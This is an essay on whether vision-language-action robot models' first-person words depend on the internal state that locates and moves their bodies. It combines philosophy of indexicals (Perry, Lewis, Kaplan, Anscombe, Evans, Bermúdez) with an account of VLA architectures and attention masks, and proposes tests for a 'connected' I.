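# First-person words and bodily self-location in vision-language-action robot models

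## Robot models that speak, see and move, and the problem of the first person

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs commands for a robot's motors. Engineers usually build one from a language model that has already learned from text and pictures on the internet, and that uses the word "I" fluently before it has ever controlled a motor. To control a robot, the VLA must also act from the body's current position. To reach for a cup, for example, it has to move the arm from where the arm already is. The same machine therefore combines fluent use of "I" with a practical sensitivity to its own position, and it is an open question whether the two are related. Answering it requires some knowledge of how these robots work and some philosophy of the word "I".

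### One control cycle

Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, define a vision-language-action (VLA) model as one that takes images and language as input, optionally with other sensory data, and generates the control commands itself. This excludes systems in which a language model only chooses from a set of ready-made skills. Some earlier robots worked that way and could do little beyond those skills. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, set the pattern that most later models follow. Its developers took a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images and answers in text, and trained it further on picture-and-text tasks from the internet together with robot recordings that covered 700 tasks in 130,000 episodes. Engineers call the pretrained VLM inside a VLA its backbone.

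Suppose someone tells a one-armed robot with a two-fingered gripper to put a cup on a shelf. The robot has two cameras, placed as in MolmoBot, a VLA that *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes. One camera stays still and views the workspace from outside, while the other sits on the wrist and moves with the gripper. The cycle starts with a picture from each camera. An image encoder cuts the pictures into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The words "put the cup on the shelf" become tokens too. All the tokens pass through the layers of the backbone, where information from the pictures and the instruction mixes.

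A further input comes from the body. Proprioception, in a robot, means its readings of its own joint angles, hand position and gripper opening. When the gripper hides the cup from the wrist camera, the remaining gap between the fingers can still indicate whether they have closed on something. In the notation of *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), slightly simplified, a single decision looks like this:

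*A* = π(*o*, ℓ, *S*)

Here *o* stands for the images at the moment of decision, ℓ for the instruction, *S* for the most recent proprioceptive readings and π for the network. The output *A* is an action chunk, a short table of future commands with one row for each time step, and no term in the formula represents speech. If a command consists of three numbers for shifting the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper, a chunk of ten steps contains seventy numbers. Training adjusts the network until its tables resemble the ones in recorded demonstrations.

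Designers have two main ways to get the seventy numbers out of the model. In the older one, used in RT-2, the model outputs movements as tokens, just as it outputs words. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that designers divide the range of each number into bins and assign these to the least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the backbone then produces the chunk one token at a time. The same output layer can therefore produce the word "I" or a turn of the wrist. The newer way adds an action expert, a separate and smaller set of weights that turns the backbone's internal states into continuous motor commands. The expert usually uses flow matching, which starts from a table of random numbers and shifts it in small steps towards a usable chunk. At each step, the expert predicts the direction of the shift from the current table, the step number and the backbone's states. MolmoBot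 takes ten steps. According to *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), the backbone runs only once per cycle, and the expert reuses its stored results at every step. *KerColle* (2026), a study of how to run these models faster, describes flow matching as the dominant choice and finds it in π0.5, GR00T N1 and Gemini Robotics 1.5, from Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind respectively.

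The robot then carries out part of the chunk. In a worked example in *VLALagBench* (2026), the network predicts ten actions, the robot executes five, and a new chunk replaces the rest. By then the hand is closer to the cup and the cameras deliver different pictures, so the cycle corrects itself. The tasks in *rMuscle* (2026) typically took between 4 and 40 such rounds. Since the arm keeps moving while the network computes, some controllers set the first few actions of the new chunk to match those the robot has already committed to. Without some such alignment, a late chunk may not fit where the arm is when the chunk takes over, which can make the arm jump.

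Some robots also have a planner, a separate, slower model that talks, reasons and sends instructions to the controller. If someone says "tidy the kitchen", the planner might send the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". When the robot says "I'm putting the cup away", the sentence may come from the planner, which need not receive any joint readings, or from the VLA's backbone, if the VLA can still produce text. Designs differ in what the backbone receives. Proprioception enters it in SmolVLA, a small open model from Hugging Face, but goes to the action expert in π0 and GR00T N1.

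The language side of these models clearly affects the robot's movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 the action expert receives the scene and the instruction only through the backbone, so any errors there carry over to the arm. This doesn't show that the robot's "I" affects movement too. A backbone holds a lot of information at once, and the part that helps to locate a cup may have no bearing on which pronoun the model writes.

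### The shopper with the torn sack

The philosophical half of the question goes back to an example in Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor, pushing his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Finally Perry realized that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

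From his first lap around the counter, Perry believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief was true, and he was that shopper, but it only led him to circle the counter again. He stopped only when he came to believe what he would have expressed as "I am making a mess".

John Perry argues that believing "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which is again a first-person belief. Without that belief, he remarks, "John Perry is making a mess" explains his behaviour no better than "de Gaulle is making a mess" would. Replacing the name with a description does not help. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher, and if he had shaved and forgotten it, the description would not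 even have fitted him. "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where, and Perry calls it essential because no substitute for it preserves the explanation.

Perry's variant with mirrors comes closest to the robot's situation. In it, mirrors stand at both ends of the counter, and Perry sees his own reflection but takes it for the other shopper. He could point and correctly say, "he is making a mess", and his belief would be about the right man and based on seeing him. Yet he would walk faster to catch up with the man, because he would not realize that he was looking at himself. Similarly, a robot's fixed camera may show an arm, but the image alone does not establish that the next command will move that arm.

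Perry concludes that what a person believes is different from the state the person is in when believing it. All the shoppers who have ever been ready to say "I am making a mess" believe different things, since each belief is about a different shopper. But they share a state, which explains why each of them, given ordinary good will, looks into his own cart. Perry writes that readiness to utter the sentence is one criterion for being in the state, "at least for articulate sincere adults", and this condition matters when the speaker is a machine. In a person, readiness to say the sentence goes with readiness to act on it. A language model can be ready to produce "I am making a mess" because such sentences are common in its training text, and in that case its readiness is not evidence of the state that leads shoppers to check their carts.

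Many readers took Perry to hold that an agent needs an inner word, a mental "I" or "now", before it can act. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry denies having claimed this. A man who sees a full mug arrive at his table learns something about himself as well as the mug, namely that he has a beer in front of him, and he reaches for it. He needs no inner pronoun to do this, because seeing already gives him information about what is around him, and reaching already moves his own arm. If that is right for people and other animals, a robot controller can bring the gripper to the cup without anything that deserves the name "I". Philosophers still dispute how much indexicals explain, and Perry counts Ruth Millikan, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever among his critics. Researchers can ask whether a robot's sentences and movements depend on one state without settling that dispute.

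### Locating oneself in a world

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, makes Perry's point more exact. He argues that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and he calls this belief *de se*, about oneself. The view he sets out to replace holds that to believe something is to accept a proposition, which is the set of possible worlds where it holds. Lewis treats belief in propositions as a special case of belief *de se*. A person who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone, for example, ascribes to himself the property of living in one of the worlds where it does. A person can also ascribe to himself the property of standing in aisle five, but no proposition corresponds to that property, because some inhabitants of a world have it and others don't.

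David Lewis borrows one example from Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building. The books help him narrow down which world he lives in, but he cannot learn from them alone that he is Lingens or which aisle he is standing in. In a second example, two gods know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. They have no propositions left to learn, so they must lack some other kind of knowledge.

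In a robotic version of the case, two identical arms stand on opposite sides of a table, and a data file lists, in room coordinates, every joint angle of both arms and the position of the cup. The file describes the table completely, but a controller cannot use it to grasp the cup until something determines which arm its commands will reach. In a working robot, the cables determine this by carrying commands to one arm and readings back from the same arm. The result is self-location in an engineering sense, which is information about where things are relative to the robot's own body, in a form that can guide movement. This is much less than a belief *de se*. A thermostat nearly has it, and the controller needs no belief about who it is. But it provides what the file lacked, and the question about a robot's "I" is whether the word is connected to this information.

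### What the rule for "I" leaves open

A robot does not pass the test just by saying "I am holding the cup" while it holds the cup. David Kaplan's account of indexicals in *Demonstratives* (1977) shows why. Kaplan separates two kinds of meaning. The content of "I" on a given occasion is the person it refers to. Its character is the rule that fixes the content from the context, which for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer. This rule is an almost trivial function that takes a context with an agent, a time, a place and a world, and returns the agent.

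The rule does not require speakers to know who they are. "I" still refers to the speaker, even one who points at someone else while saying it or believes they are someone else. Kaplan imagines a kidnapped heiress in the trunk of a car who doesn't know the time or where she is. When she thinks "It is quiet here now", her "here" still refers to the place she is in. Kaplan also holds that there is more to first-person thought than reference. A man who sees his own reflection with his pants on fire will behave quite differently depending on whether he thinks "his pants are on fire" or "my pants are on fire", even though both thoughts have the same content.

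Under this rule, if the robot at the shelf counts as the speaker, its "I" refers to the robot, and the sentence is true as long as the cup is in the gripper. This holds whether the sentence was based on the finger sensors, on a camera image in which any onlooker could have seen the same thing, or only on the instruction, since text about cups and shelves tends to continue that way. But the robot may not be a speaker at all. Kaplan notes that certain intentions make a sound the pronoun "I" instead of a nickname for somebody called Irving, and it is doubtful whether a robot has intentions. If the planner runs on a distant server, it is also unclear whether the speaker is the planner, the robot or the two together. Even if all of this is settled in the robot's favour, correct reference and a true sentence do not show whether the "I" plays any part in how the robot finds its way to the shelf.

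*What "I" Means, Technically*, a blog essay on chatbots by anotherpanacea, draws a related distinction between "surface indexicality", where the pronoun only marks a role in the conversation, and a system's representation of itself as located in the world it models. The essay holds that most current language models have only the first. Its argument is philosophical, and it reports no experiment. Its conclusion also does not automatically extend to robots, because a VLA, unlike a chatbot, has a controller that responds to the position of a body. It remains uncertain whether a VLA's use of "I" is connected to that controller.

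In Perry's supermarket example, the same mental state made him ready to say "I am making a mess" and made him stop his cart and reach for the sack. He could have acted without speaking. Similarly, if a robot's arm still finds the shelf after someone switches off its text output, that is little evidence that its words are unconnected to its movements, because one internal state may produce both. A VLA's "I" is connected to its body if its first-person words depend on the same internal state that locates and moves that body. No published study is known to have settled whether this is true of any VLA.

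The inquiry can begin without experiments, with a definition of "connected" strict enough to exclude a robot that gets its sentences right only as a well-placed observer would. The next step is to check the wiring, because a signal that never reaches the part that produces text cannot shape the words. Then come the training data, which may account for the "I" without any help from the body, and the controller, which must keep track of the body for the words to have anything to connect to. Experiments on behaviour become informative only after these steps. They can test first whether the robot's statements about its movement match the movement, and then what it says and does when the evidence about itself conflicts. The most demanding test is to change the state inside the network that locates the arm and see whether the sentences change along with the motion.

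## What would count as a connected "I"

Suppose the robot at the shelf closes its gripper on the cup and outputs the true sentence "I am holding the cup". At least three processes could have produced that sentence.

A robot's "I" would be connected if its words came from the same internal state that the controller uses to locate and move the hand. If the cup slipped from the fingers, that state would change, and the next movement and the next sentence would change with it. The "I" would be inferred if the model recognized in a camera image that a white gripper had closed on a cup, and concluded that it was holding the cup because its prompt described it as the white robot. An onlooker with the same image and description could reach the same conclusion. The "I" would be unconnected if the model were only continuing a pattern from ordinary text, where a request to pick up a cup often comes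 shortly before a report of holding one. It could produce that report whatever the gripper was doing.

Let *z* be the internal state that locates and moves the body, *e* the evidence that an observer could also have, and *p* the wording of the conversation so far. The movement depends on *z* in all three cases, since the arm does find the cup. The hypotheses differ only over the words:

- connected: the words depend on *z*;
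- inferred: the words depend on *e*, together with an assumption of the form "I am that robot";
- unconnected: the words depend on *p* alone.

Dependence on *z* has to be fairly specific. In almost any VLA that can talk, speech and movement both rely on the early processing of the camera image, so blurring the image would disrupt both even if they were otherwise unconnected. For them to count as connected, changing the shared state should change both where the arm goes and what the robot says about its own arm, but not what it says about the colour of the cup or the position of a second arm.

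Whether "I" is connected depends more on how the robot's words use sensor data than on the kind of sensor. If a controller locates the hand mainly by sight and the robot's words draw on that estimate, they are connected, because an error in the estimate affects both the arm's movement and the sentence. A planner might instead receive a printout of joint angles labelled "robot 2", be told that it is robot 2, and correctly report that its arm is bent. Its "I" is inferred even though the evidence is proprioceptive, because anyone holding the printout could make the same inference. Different hypotheses may also fit different sentences from the same robot. For example, "My gripper is closed" could be connected in a model that says "I love helping in the kitchen" only out of a habit learned from text.

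### People who call themselves "A"

In *The First Person*, Anscombe (1975) gives a philosophical model of the inferred "I". She imagines a society in which everyone has two names. One is a letter from B to Z, marked on the chest and back, where its bearer cannot see it. The other is "A", marked on the inside of everyone's wrist. People use the letters B to Z to report what others do, and "A" to report what they do themselves. If B says "A dropped the plate", the report is correct if B dropped it.

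B learns about "A" by looking, by inference, and from what others say about "B". Except in mirrors, he never sees the whole of this person, but he sees some parts unusually well. He can also mistake someone else's wrist for his own when he sees "A" on it. For readers who find these people too inhuman to imagine, Elizabeth Anscombe suggests machines with scanning devices, marked in the same way and programmed to turn what appears on their screens into reports. A robot with a wrist camera and a VLM comes close to that description.

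She argues that "A"-users may have no self-consciousness, though each knows a lot about the person he in fact is. Yet what a speaker asserts with "A", as with "I", is true if and only if it is true of that speaker. So a tester can't tell the two words apart by checking whether the reports are true, because a robot could consistently describe its own arm correctly and still be an "A"-user.

Anscombe also drew a much more disputed conclusion, that "I" does not refer to anything. If it did, she argued, it could never fail to pick out its object, and that object would have to be present whenever someone thought "I". But a person floating numb and blindfolded in tepid water can still think "I won't let this happen again!" when their body is not present to their senses. The object could then only be a Cartesian ego, a pure thinking thing, and she took this as a reason to reject the idea that "I"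 refers. Garret (1994), in *Anscombe and the First Person*, defends the common-sense view that "I" refers to the human being who utters it, but concedes that this does not explain why judgements with "I" express self-consciousness. Testers can therefore set aside the dispute about reference and look for whatever else separates "I" from "A".

Anscombe insists that observers could notice the difference, and she borrows an example from William James. A man known as Baldy fell out of a moving carriage. When his friends stopped, he asked whether anyone had fallen out, and on hearing that Baldy had, he said "Poor Baldy!" He revealed the lapse by knowing that somebody had fallen and still looking for who it was, not by using his own name. A robot with an inferred "I" could be in a similar position after a cup slips. It could have good evidence that some gripper dropped the cup but need a further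 step before reporting "I dropped it". That step could fail with two identical arms in view, though in a room with one robot it is trivial and nobody would notice it.

A robot can have a connected "I" without using the pronoun. Anscombe imagines a language without "I", in which people use their own names as English speakers use the pronoun, and she argues that a name used this way does not work as a name when its bearer says it. By the same reasoning, we cannot tell whether a robot has a connected "I" from whether it writes "I have the cup" or "Unit 7 has the cup".

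In her positive account, Anscombe takes "I am this thing here" to mean, roughly, that this is the thing whose posture my idea of posture is about, and whose actions my intended actions will be if I carry them out. She adds that observation does not show her which body that is. This suggests testing whether a single internal state in a robot links the sentence "my arm is bent" both to the arm that must be bent for it to be true and to the arm that moves when the controller issues a command. Anscombe deliberately worked with thoughts about posture, movement and intended action, and set aside ones like "I see a variety of colours", because anyone can look and see whether a person is standing. Robot testers have the same reason to prefer sentences like "my gripper is closed" to ones like "I enjoy this".

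According to *Agency and the First Person*, a subject can act on itself externally, because of facts outside the act, or internally, because of facts within it. Someone who posts a card to the oldest resident of her street, unaware that she is the oldest, writes to herself externally. Similarly, the "A"-user's reports are about himself because of a mark on a wrist, and a robot's may be about itself because of a line in a prompt. The distinction needs care with machines, since the cables that join a controller to its arm also lie outside the computation. But a connected "I" needs no additional outside fact, because whatever makes the movement a movement of this arm also makes the sentence about this arm.

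### Wrong about the arm, right about whose it is

Wittgenstein described an accident in which he feels a pain in his arm, sees a broken arm beside him and takes it for his own, when it is his neighbour's. He is right that the arm is broken but wrong about whose it is. Shoemaker's *Self-Reference and Self-Awareness* (1968) turned this into a definition. A statement "*a* is *F*" is subject to error through misidentification if a speaker could know that a particular thing is *F* and go wrong only by taking that thing to be *a*. A statement is immune to this error if such a mistake is impossible. José Luis Bermúdez, who quotes the definition in *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998), replaces "know" with "have a warranted belief", because a belief with good grounds can still be false.

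Whether a judgement is immune therefore depends on its grounds, not its wording. In Bermúdez's example, a baritone in a choir hears a tuneful voice, takes it for his own and thinks "I am singing in tune", but the voice is his neighbour's. The belief has two parts, "that baritone is singing in tune" and "I am that baritone", and the second is false. A judgement based on bodily sense seems to have no such second part. *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* describes someone who feels that his legs are crossed. He may be wrong that they are crossed, since one calf may only be brushing against the other knee, but not about whose legs they are.

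"My gripper is closed" can also be either an inferred or a connected report. An inferred report depends on two claims, "that gripper is closed" and "that gripper is mine", and the second can be false if an identical robot is in front of the fixed camera. A connected report based on the robot's own finger readings doesn't depend on the second claim, though a jammed sensor can still make it wrong about whether the gripper is closed. Javier Vidal explores this as the difference between "I", which is immune to misidentification, and "A", which is not.

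Bermúdez also concludes that there must be an "I" that involves no identification at all. The belief "I am that baritone" itself contains "I", and if this use rested on another identification, that one would need a third, and so on without end. I don't think this shows that every inferred "I" in a machine presupposes a connected one, because the chain can end in something that is not a judgement, such as the prompt "you are the arm on the left". For Anscombe's people, it can end in a mark on the wrist.

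Philosophers disagree about whether bodily judgements are immune. *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media* notes that some writers allow immunity only to mental self-ascriptions. Shoemaker's central cases were psychological, while Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), included the body. The standard objection to Evans is a crossed-wires case, in which surgeons connect a woman's nerves to another person's arm. She feels it bend as if from the inside and says "my arm is bent". Evans answers that this feeling gives her no knowledge, so she has not learned a fact about the other arm and then assigned it to the wrong owner. Her mistake is therefore not one of identification.

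Swapping two cables is enough to create the case in a robot. Evans's answer may still hold, but the swap shows that a robot's immunity depends on normal wiring and cannot be established by inspecting its sentences. The swap should also distinguish a connected robot from one that infers its posture from the camera. If arm 1's joint readings reach arm 2's controller, both robots should move equally badly, but the connected robot should misdescribe its posture in ways that match its movement errors, while the other should describe the arm correctly.

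Immunity may also be easier to explain in a robot than in a person. The title of the paper on representational media suggests that immunity arises when information passes from one medium into another. A joint reading is a number, such as 1.2 radians, that doesn't specify whose joint it is. The system specifies an owner only when it puts the number into a sentence, and if it always uses "I" for its own readings, it has no step at which it could pick the wrong owner.

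### Information in, action out

Evans's account translates most directly into engineering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, he held that "I"-thoughts require dispositional links to incoming information and to outgoing action. A person with a headache, for example, is disposed to think "I have a headache" without first identifying the person who has it. In a footnote, Evans called then-recent work by Perry and Lewis strangely one-sided because it stressed the link to action and neglected the link to information.

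For a robot, the link to information means that when its arm is bent and someone asks, it is disposed to report a bent arm without first working out which arm is its own. The link to action means that the state behind the report also affects what the arm does next. Evans was writing about thoughts, so the spoken words need not cause the movement.

Even a motorized hinge with an angle sensor can have both links. The same reading could stop the motor at ninety degrees and make a small screen display "My arm is bent", so the sentence and the movement would depend on the same state. Such a connection is easy to build by hand. It would be interesting in a VLA because the model would have learned it without anyone installing it, and because the VLA also uses "I" in a vast range of other sentences.

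Evans had a further requirement that excludes the hinge: to think of oneself, one has to grasp that one is an object among many in an objective world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this requirement to P. F. Strawson's reading of Kant. *The Self in Question* quotes Evans's view that self-consciousness involves a subject of judgements thinking about himself, and hence about "a subject of judgments". Under his related generality constraint, someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*, for a reasonable range of cases. The hinge fails this constraint because it has only one sentence. A robot that meets it can apply "holding the cup" to itself, another arm or a person, and can also apply "left of the sink" to itself.

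Both ideas have critics. *The generality of particular thought* rejects Evans's strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. Sainsbury (2025) argues against the related requirement that a thinker be able to distinguish the object of a thought from all other things. He holds that anyone who can refer to a thing can think about it, and that acquiring a name for a thing is an easy way to start referring to it. If he is right, a robot might think about itself without being able to tell itself from every other robot.

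It seems best to measure this ability separately from the connection. A language model can already combine "I" with almost any predicate, because human writers do, so success here would not favour any of the three hypotheses. A VLA probably starts with plenty of generality and an uncertain link to the body, the reverse of the hinge. A robot that had both would be impressive. It would describe its own arm from the state that moves it, and use the same words correctly for the arm across the table.

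### A speaker that learned the word first

Bermúdez's book starts from a circularity in the view that being self-conscious is just having mastered the word "I". Suppose the rule for the word is that whoever uses it refers to himself. People can refer to themselves without realizing it. In Bermúdez's example, he thinks that the next driver fined for bad parking in the middle of Cambridge will deserve it, and that driver turns out to be him. So the rule has to say that the speaker refers to himself *as himself*, and nobody can explain that phrase without using "I". Saying that the speaker refers to himself as the producer of the word doesn't help, because he would have to know that he himself produced it, which is again first-person knowledge.

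He avoids the circularity by denying that all self-consciousness involves language and concepts. He argues that creatures with neither can represent the world, and that some of these representations count as primitive self-consciousness. They are nonconceptual, which means that a creature can have them without the concepts needed to describe them. Among other topics, he discusses perception from a point of view. A crawling infant that steers round a chair leg uses information about where the leg is relative to itself, years before it can say so. First-person language can then build on these earlier abilities.

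A VLA's backbone wrote fluent sentences with "I" before it had any motor to control, which reverses the order Bermúdez describes. This need not refute him, because mastery of "I" in his sense includes knowing that one produced the word oneself. A model can write grammatical first-person sentences without knowing that, so the language model may lack mastery despite its fluency.

The reply risks making the claim untestable. If lacking bodily self-location is enough to show that a fluent machine hasn't mastered "I", no machine could ever be a counterexample. A test needs an independent sign of mastery, such as the ability to tell the sentences one has written from those someone else has inserted into the record, and to act on the difference. A bodiless language model that did this reliably would give us good reason to doubt that the body has to come first.

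It would still not settle whether Bermúdez is right. He wants an account of concepts to fit the way a thinker acquires them "in the normal course of cognitive development", and a VLA's training is nothing like that. It learned its pronouns from text by people who had bodies and points of view, so its fluency may depend on those people's nonconceptual self-location. I conclude that a VLA's learning language first refutes him only if we read his claim as covering every possible speaker. If later training on a robot did connect the inherited "I" to the controller, it would show that nonconceptual self-location can be added after the language it supports, and his claim that it is a foundation would survive.

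Roboticists have mostly worked in the order he would expect. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) reviews machines that model a "minimal self", made up of a sense of owning a body and of being the source of one's movements. Its examples include a star-shaped robot that continuously builds a model of its own body, and humanoids that come to distinguish self from other through self-touch or visual feedback. The paper reports broad agreement that a minimal self needs no beliefs about itself and no idea of itself as lasting through time. A robot with only a minimal self might have much of what Bermúdez calls primitive self-consciousness without having a pronoun to express it.

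### If the first person does no special work

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), deny that first-person thought has a special role in explaining action, and Ofra Magidor agrees with them in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). If they are right, Perry's shopper shows nothing peculiar about "I". People often know something about a thing under one description but fail to act on it because they don't recognize the thing under another. A guest who knows that the glass from the kitchen contains salt water may still drink from the glass on the left if she doesn't realize they are the same glass. On this view, the shopper who doesn't realize that he is the one with the torn sack makes the same ordinary mistake.

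The sceptic can then explain the action without the first person. John Perry believes that John Perry is making a mess, wants John Perry to stop, and can stop, so he does. Perry objects that he must also believe that he is John Perry. The sceptic replies that an agent doesn't consult a belief about who he is before he moves, because moving his own body is the only thing he can do directly. Robot controllers seem to support this, since nothing in the formula for an action chunk identifies the robot as "me".

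Defenders of the first person have a better argument than the shopper example. Suppose you and I both believe that I am about to step in front of a bus, and we both want me to avoid it. I step back and you shout. Neither of us has failed to recognize anyone under a description, so the problem of the two glasses does not arise. Something must explain why the same belief and desire lead to different actions, and the natural candidate is that I think of the endangered person as myself.

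A sceptic will say that our abilities explain it, since I can move my legs and you can't. But abilities alone don't explain the case with the mirrors, where Perry could stop his own cart but chased his reflection instead. The sceptic has to add that Perry lacked the relevant belief under the right name, and the right name is the one tied to his own movements. The two sides then agree that some representation has to be connected to the agent's own body, but disagree about whether that makes it first-personal in any deep sense.

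The central criterion holds even if first-person thought is nothing special, because whether a robot's sentences depend on the state that moves its arm is a causal question. Immunity to error through misidentification is still informative, but it shows only how information reached a sentence, and a sceptic can add that words such as "here" may have it too. However, we can't infer first-person thought from skilled movement, or use a connected "I" to explain the skill.

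The sceptics also suggest a useful control, which is to repeat every test of "I" with the robot's name in its place. If every manipulation affects "Unit 7 is holding the cup" and "I am holding the cup" in the same way, researchers have found words that depend on the body, but the pronoun adds nothing beyond the name.

### Consciousness is a different question

These criteria concern what a robot's words depend on, not whether the robot feels anything. Anscombe, following James, distinguished consciousness from self-consciousness. Baldy, for example, was awake and talking when he asked who had fallen out. The motorized hinge has a connection, though nobody would call it conscious. Failing the criteria doesn't show that a robot feels nothing, either, because an infant who can't yet speak fails every test that relies on words.

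Prescott and colleagues mention the view that no non-biological system can have subjective experience, which would mean that a VLA could meet every criterion in this section and feel nothing. Even if that view is mistaken, meeting the criteria would establish only that certain sentences and movements share a cause.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Accurate reports in everyday conditions are weak evidence of a connected "I". If a robot completes nine out of ten grasps, a model that always outputs "I am holding the cup" after an instruction to pick it up will be correct 90% of the time, even though its "I" is unconnected. Testing it on failed grasps would reveal this, but wouldn't detect an unconnected "I" in a model that infers the outcome accurately from camera images. To distinguish a connected "I" from an inferred one, a tester needs cases in which the state that guides the arm differs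 from what an observer would conclude.

The comparison also has to take place before the next camera image arrives. If an experimenter changes the internal state and the arm swings left, that image will show the arm on the left, and the model's first-person statements will then place it there even if the "I" is only inferred. The predictions below follow from the definitions and are not results.

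| | Connected "I" | Inferred "I" | Unconnected "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports** | Follow the body, including when the robot's name and appearance are missing from the prompt | Follow the body as long as the evidence shows which robot is speaking | Follow the instruction and the usual course of such conversations |
| **Errors** | Match the errors in movement: if the arm reaches as though it were further left, the robot says that it is further left | Include correct descriptions of the wrong robot, especially beside an identical one | Unrelated to errors in movement, such as a report of success after a failed grasp |
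| **Conflicting evidence** | Words side with whichever source the arm acts on | Words side with what an observer would conclude, even if the arm acts on something else | Words side with the prompt |
| **Internal interventions** | A change to the state that locates the arm alters movement and first-person reports together, and spares reports about other arms | The same change alters movement but not words until new evidence arrives; a change to the model's information about which robot it is alters words | The same change alters movement only; words change with the representation of the text |

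## Which sensor and motor signals can reach the robot's words

The predictions for a connected "I" only make sense for a robot whose words could depend on the state that moves its arm. A description of the architecture can often rule out such dependence, so researchers should check it before testing what the robot says.

### How to trace a path

The VLAs discussed here are transformers, networks in which tokens exchange information only through an operation called attention. In each layer, every token collects a weighted average of what other tokens offer. *FineART* (2026), which presents a dataset and a model for two-armed robots, writes this operation out for its backbone. For a single token *i*, it amounts to:

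*output*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + *M*ᵢⱼ)

Here *v*ⱼ is the information carried by token *j*. The match between *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ, two lists of *d* numbers, determines how much of it token *i* receives. Designers set an entry of the attention mask *M* to zero where token *i* may attend to token *j*, and to minus infinity where it may not. The softmax function turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero, so token *i* receives none of *v*ⱼ.

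Joint readings can still reach the words when the attention mask blocks the direct path. Suppose the word tokens cannot attend to the joint readings but can attend to the image tokens, which can attend to the joint readings. The first layer then brings the elbow angle into the image tokens, and the second brings it from there into the words. A tester therefore has to look for any chain of permitted steps no longer than the network's number of layers.

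Another barrier, the stop-gradient, applies only during training. A network learns from gradients, which specify how to change each weight to reduce an error. A stop-gradient passes a number forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when training computes the gradients, so errors measured after that point no longer change the weights before it. This limits what those weights can learn but, unlike a mask, doesn't restrict which signals the robot's words can depend on when it runs.

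The check has four steps:

1. Find out which model produces the sentences that people hear or read, and whether the same model produces the motor commands.
2. List the inputs of each model, including joint readings, past commands and earlier text.
3. Use the attention mask to look for a chain of permitted steps from the body's signals to the words.
4. Mark the stopped gradients, and find out what else trained the weights behind them.

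### Movements in the vocabulary

RT-2 (2023) and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, connect speech and movement most directly, because a single language model predicts both. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *VLANeXt Family*, a large comparison of VLA designs, that OpenVLA uses one current camera image and no proprioception. Without proprioception, it has to locate its hand from the image.

If a robot receives no joint readings, a connected "I" would have to rely on a visual estimate of the hand's position that guides both the movement and the words. The robot can't report anything from bodily sense, and if someone covered the camera, neither its words nor its movements could depend on where the arm is.

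Whether motor commands can reach the robot's words depends on which the model writes first. The model writes one token at a time, and each token can attend to the ones before it, so a sentence written after a command could draw on that command. A sentence written before the command can influence it but cannot report it. If the robot takes a new picture and starts a new sequence right after each command, the model never writes a sentence with that command in context, even though it could use the command if it did.

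Designers have since taken movements out of the vocabulary, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest why. They built a small model on the RT-2 pattern and tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded in 19.8% of attempts on the part of LIBERO that varies the layout of objects. Giving movements a separate two-layer output module raised the rate to 30.2%, and a twelve-layer module raised it to 64.4%. The 19.8% rate is a poor guide to how the original models perform, since OpenVLA reaches 84.7% on the same tasks, but the increases still support using a separate module. A robot with such a module could compute its hand's position there, and the part of the model that produces its words may be unable to access the result.

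### A one-way mask in π0

Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) has such a place. Its image and instruction tokens go through the backbone, a VLM called PaliGemma, while its joint state and unfinished action chunk go through the action expert. The two sets of weights interact only through attention. An appendix gives the mask, which divides the tokens into three blocks:

| Tokens | May attend to images and instruction | May attend to joint state | May attend to actions |
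|---|---|---|---|
| **Images and instruction** | Yes | No | No |
| **Joint state** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Actions** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row shows that no image or instruction token can attend to the joint state, so joint readings cannot reach the robot's words directly or through the image tokens. The developers chose this mask to keep the backbone's input close to PaliGemma's original training data. The mask also saves time because the network processes the joint state only once per action chunk.

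As its developers use it, π0 produces no text. They keep only the outputs for the action tokens, and for longer jobs such as clearing a table, they use a separate VLM to choose π0's next step. If someone restored the backbone's text output, its words could depend on the images and the instruction, but not on the joint readings or the motor commands being prepared. With the cameras covered, the action expert would still receive the elbow's angle, but any text the backbone produced about the elbow would be a guess.

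The mask still allows one connection between the robot's words and its movements. The backbone may form a visual estimate of where the gripper is, and the action expert can read that estimate. If the action expert uses it to steer, a restored sentence about the gripper could depend on part of what guides the arm. How large a part depends on how the controller weighs sight against joint readings when they disagree. If a test showed that π0's words and movements both changed with the estimate, it would establish a connection through sight, but the words still couldn't draw on the joint readings.

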